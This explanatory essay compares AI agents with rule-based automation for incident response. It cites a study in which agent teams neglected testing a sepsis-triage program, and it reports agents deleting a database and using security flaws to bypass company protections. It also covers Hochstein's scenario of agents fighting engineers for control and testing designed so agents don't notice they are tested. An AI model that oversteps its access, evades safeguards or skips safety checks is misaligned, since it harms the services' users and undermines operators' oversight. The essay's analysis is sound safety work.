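Rule-based systems also change often. McAfee released new rules almost every day, and one of them disabled thousands of machines. But an engineer can see what changed by comparing the old and new rules, whereas comparing two models requires testing them again.

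Retesting doesn't have to take another 30 weeks. A company can replay recorded incidents to each new model, although the agent can't investigate anything the recordings left out. It can also give the agent live alerts and record the actions it proposes without carrying them out. These alerts are the same as in normal use, so the agent has little evidence that it is being tested. Using live alerts also avoids the differences between simulators and real networks that cause problems for policies trained in simulation. This method works well for testing the agent's first decision but less well for a long repair, because the agent would soon notice that its actions have no effect.

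### Checking left to others

A company might use one agent to investigate an incident, another to make changes and a third to tell customers. Each could do its job correctly while none checks whether the service works. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in software development by giving the same tasks to a single Claude agent and to a team of nine, with one manager and eight programmers.

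In one task, they had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals on the test data. Of 100 patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each, which comes to $1,080 per patient averaged over all 100. The researchers measured how much safety each arrangement gave up.

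The teams' programs caught a smaller share of cases than the single agents' programs did. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 5 and 1 with the two less capable models. In a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. An operator therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how one agent behaves, or even from how the same team behaved on another task.

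Srinivasan and colleagues had another model check the transcripts for diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone leaves a problem to somebody else. With Mythos Preview, teams tested the finished program less often than a single agent did. They were also less likely to discover that it was missing patients, and less likely to try to fix the problem once they found it. The table below shows how much various arrangements improved on the ordinary team across the five models. The last column uses a statistical model to remove the part of the improvement linked to testing, discovering and fixing.

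| Arrangement | Improvement, in percentage points | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Team with a group chat | 13 | 3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 | 14 |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 32 | 12 |

Most of the single agent's advantage disappears in the last column, so the three behaviours seem to account for most of the gap. The written specification worked differently, hardly affecting how often the agents tested the program but probably making them more cautious in their own parts of the work. The improvement with the group chat could be due to chance. In the news task, these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only with Opus 4.7, so diffusion of responsibility can't explain all of it.

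Having the agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when their instructions emphasised safety. This weakens the case for designs in which one copy of a model approves another's actions.

The experiment used only Claude models and did not involve live incidents. Research on bystanders and on the *Challenger* disaster suggests that human teams have the same weakness. A rule-based system avoids it only because its parts check nothing beyond what they were programmed to check.

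The most reliable remedy was a safety lead that could change any file in the project, whoever was responsible for it. On a live system, this would mean giving one agent very broad access, which is the danger illustrated by the PocketOS case. The behavior behind the team members' failure was also partly good, because they stayed within their assigned tasks. If the PocketOS agent had done the same, it would have left the database alone.

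A lead agent might be safer if it could stop other agents and call a person, but not make changes itself. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test this. They did have the programmers report safety concerns to the manager, who could read files but not edit them, and this didn't close the gap. One reason may be that the programmers had to find a fault before they could report it. A lead that can't make changes would therefore at least need to be responsible for testing the whole system.

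### The case that learned agents are safer

Many of the worst recorded failures came from software that did exactly what its rules required. An agent in place of McAfee's program might have recognised svchost.exe as part of Windows. An agent in place of Cloudflare's automated task might have asked an engineer why a routine clean-up had returned more than 4,000 address ranges before deleting them. An agent could have read the documentation before the R2 takedown and warned the operator that the gateway served every customer. Toth's software can use only dependencies that someone has entered or that appear in network settings, but an agent can look for others in code, old tickets and manuals.

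Agents have also become less destructive. *Overview*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that destructive actions fell from 25% to 0.8% in tests over two model generations. Successful prompt injections fell from about 20% to almost none.

But agents' permissions have also grown. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) says that the company now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. The paper treats the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do as separate parts of the risk. A fall from 25% to 0.8% makes destructive actions about 31 times rarer, but the expected damage has still gone up if the average failure does more than 31 times as much damage because the agent now controls a whole service instead of one developer's files.

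These results also compare new models only with old ones. A more useful test would give the same incidents to an agent, a fixed playbook and an experienced person, and count the disruption each causes. A limited search found no such test of language-model agents. In the Swedish experiment, which came closest, people caused far less disruption than the learned policies did, but those policies couldn't read documentation or ask questions. Google's 10% reduction in the time to mitigate incidents came from suggestions to people, who still made the decisions.

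An agent may not be the best tool for familiar faults. Bilal and colleagues point out that methods based on causal reasoning and dependency maps can locate some faults with less computing power, using reasoning that people can follow. They suggest that agents should complement these methods, not hide or replace them. The argument for agents is stronger for faults that no playbook covers, but nobody has tested what the agent will do in those cases.

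### Hochstein's warning about agents on call

Boris Tane, who founded a company based on the idea, argues that agents should be the first to respond to operational problems. They would fix what they can and call a person only when a problem is new to them, after gathering the evidence.

Lorin Hochstein, who writes about failures in complex systems, expects some teams to follow this advice and the agents to succeed in many cases. But in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) predicts that agents will eventually make a serious incident much worse. He sees operations work as a control problem, since its purpose is to keep a system healthy, and an agent on call as a form of control automation. According to Ashby's law, a controller has to be more complex to handle a wider range of situations. An agent's complexity might let it deal with faults that no playbook covers,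 but it also makes the agent's behaviour harder for people to predict.

Tane's plan relies on an agent recognising that a problem is beyond it. Hochstein worries about what happens when it doesn't:

1. A fault occurs that is too complicated for the agents.
2. They try to repair it anyway and make it worse.
3. They keep trying, until they call a person or somebody notices.
4. The engineers now have to understand the original fault, the effects of the failed repairs, and agents that may still be making changes.

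He can imagine engineers fighting the agents for control of the system, much as the simulated users and the defender did by accident in the Swedish experiment.

Hochstein compares this with the crashes of Air France 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX, to which the behaviour of automated controls contributed. Those controls followed rules that engineers had written, so unexpected behaviour isn't peculiar to learned systems. However, he thinks agents add to the problem because they don't pursue goals the way people do. His example is the Hugging Face incident. A colleague who used unknown security flaws to get around the company's own protections would seem unreasonable, and people normally plan their work assuming that colleagues are reasonable. He also doubts that better models will be easier to understand.

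This is a prediction, and Hochstein doesn't estimate how often such incidents will happen or compare them with the outages that agents would prevent. Some precautions are already available. Better calibration would make an agent more likely to call for help in time, and a limit on failed attempts would force it to call even if it remained confident. Google's "red button" would end the fight for control but wouldn't undo the failed repairs, so the engineers would still need a complete record of the agents' commands to separate the original fault from the damage the agents added.
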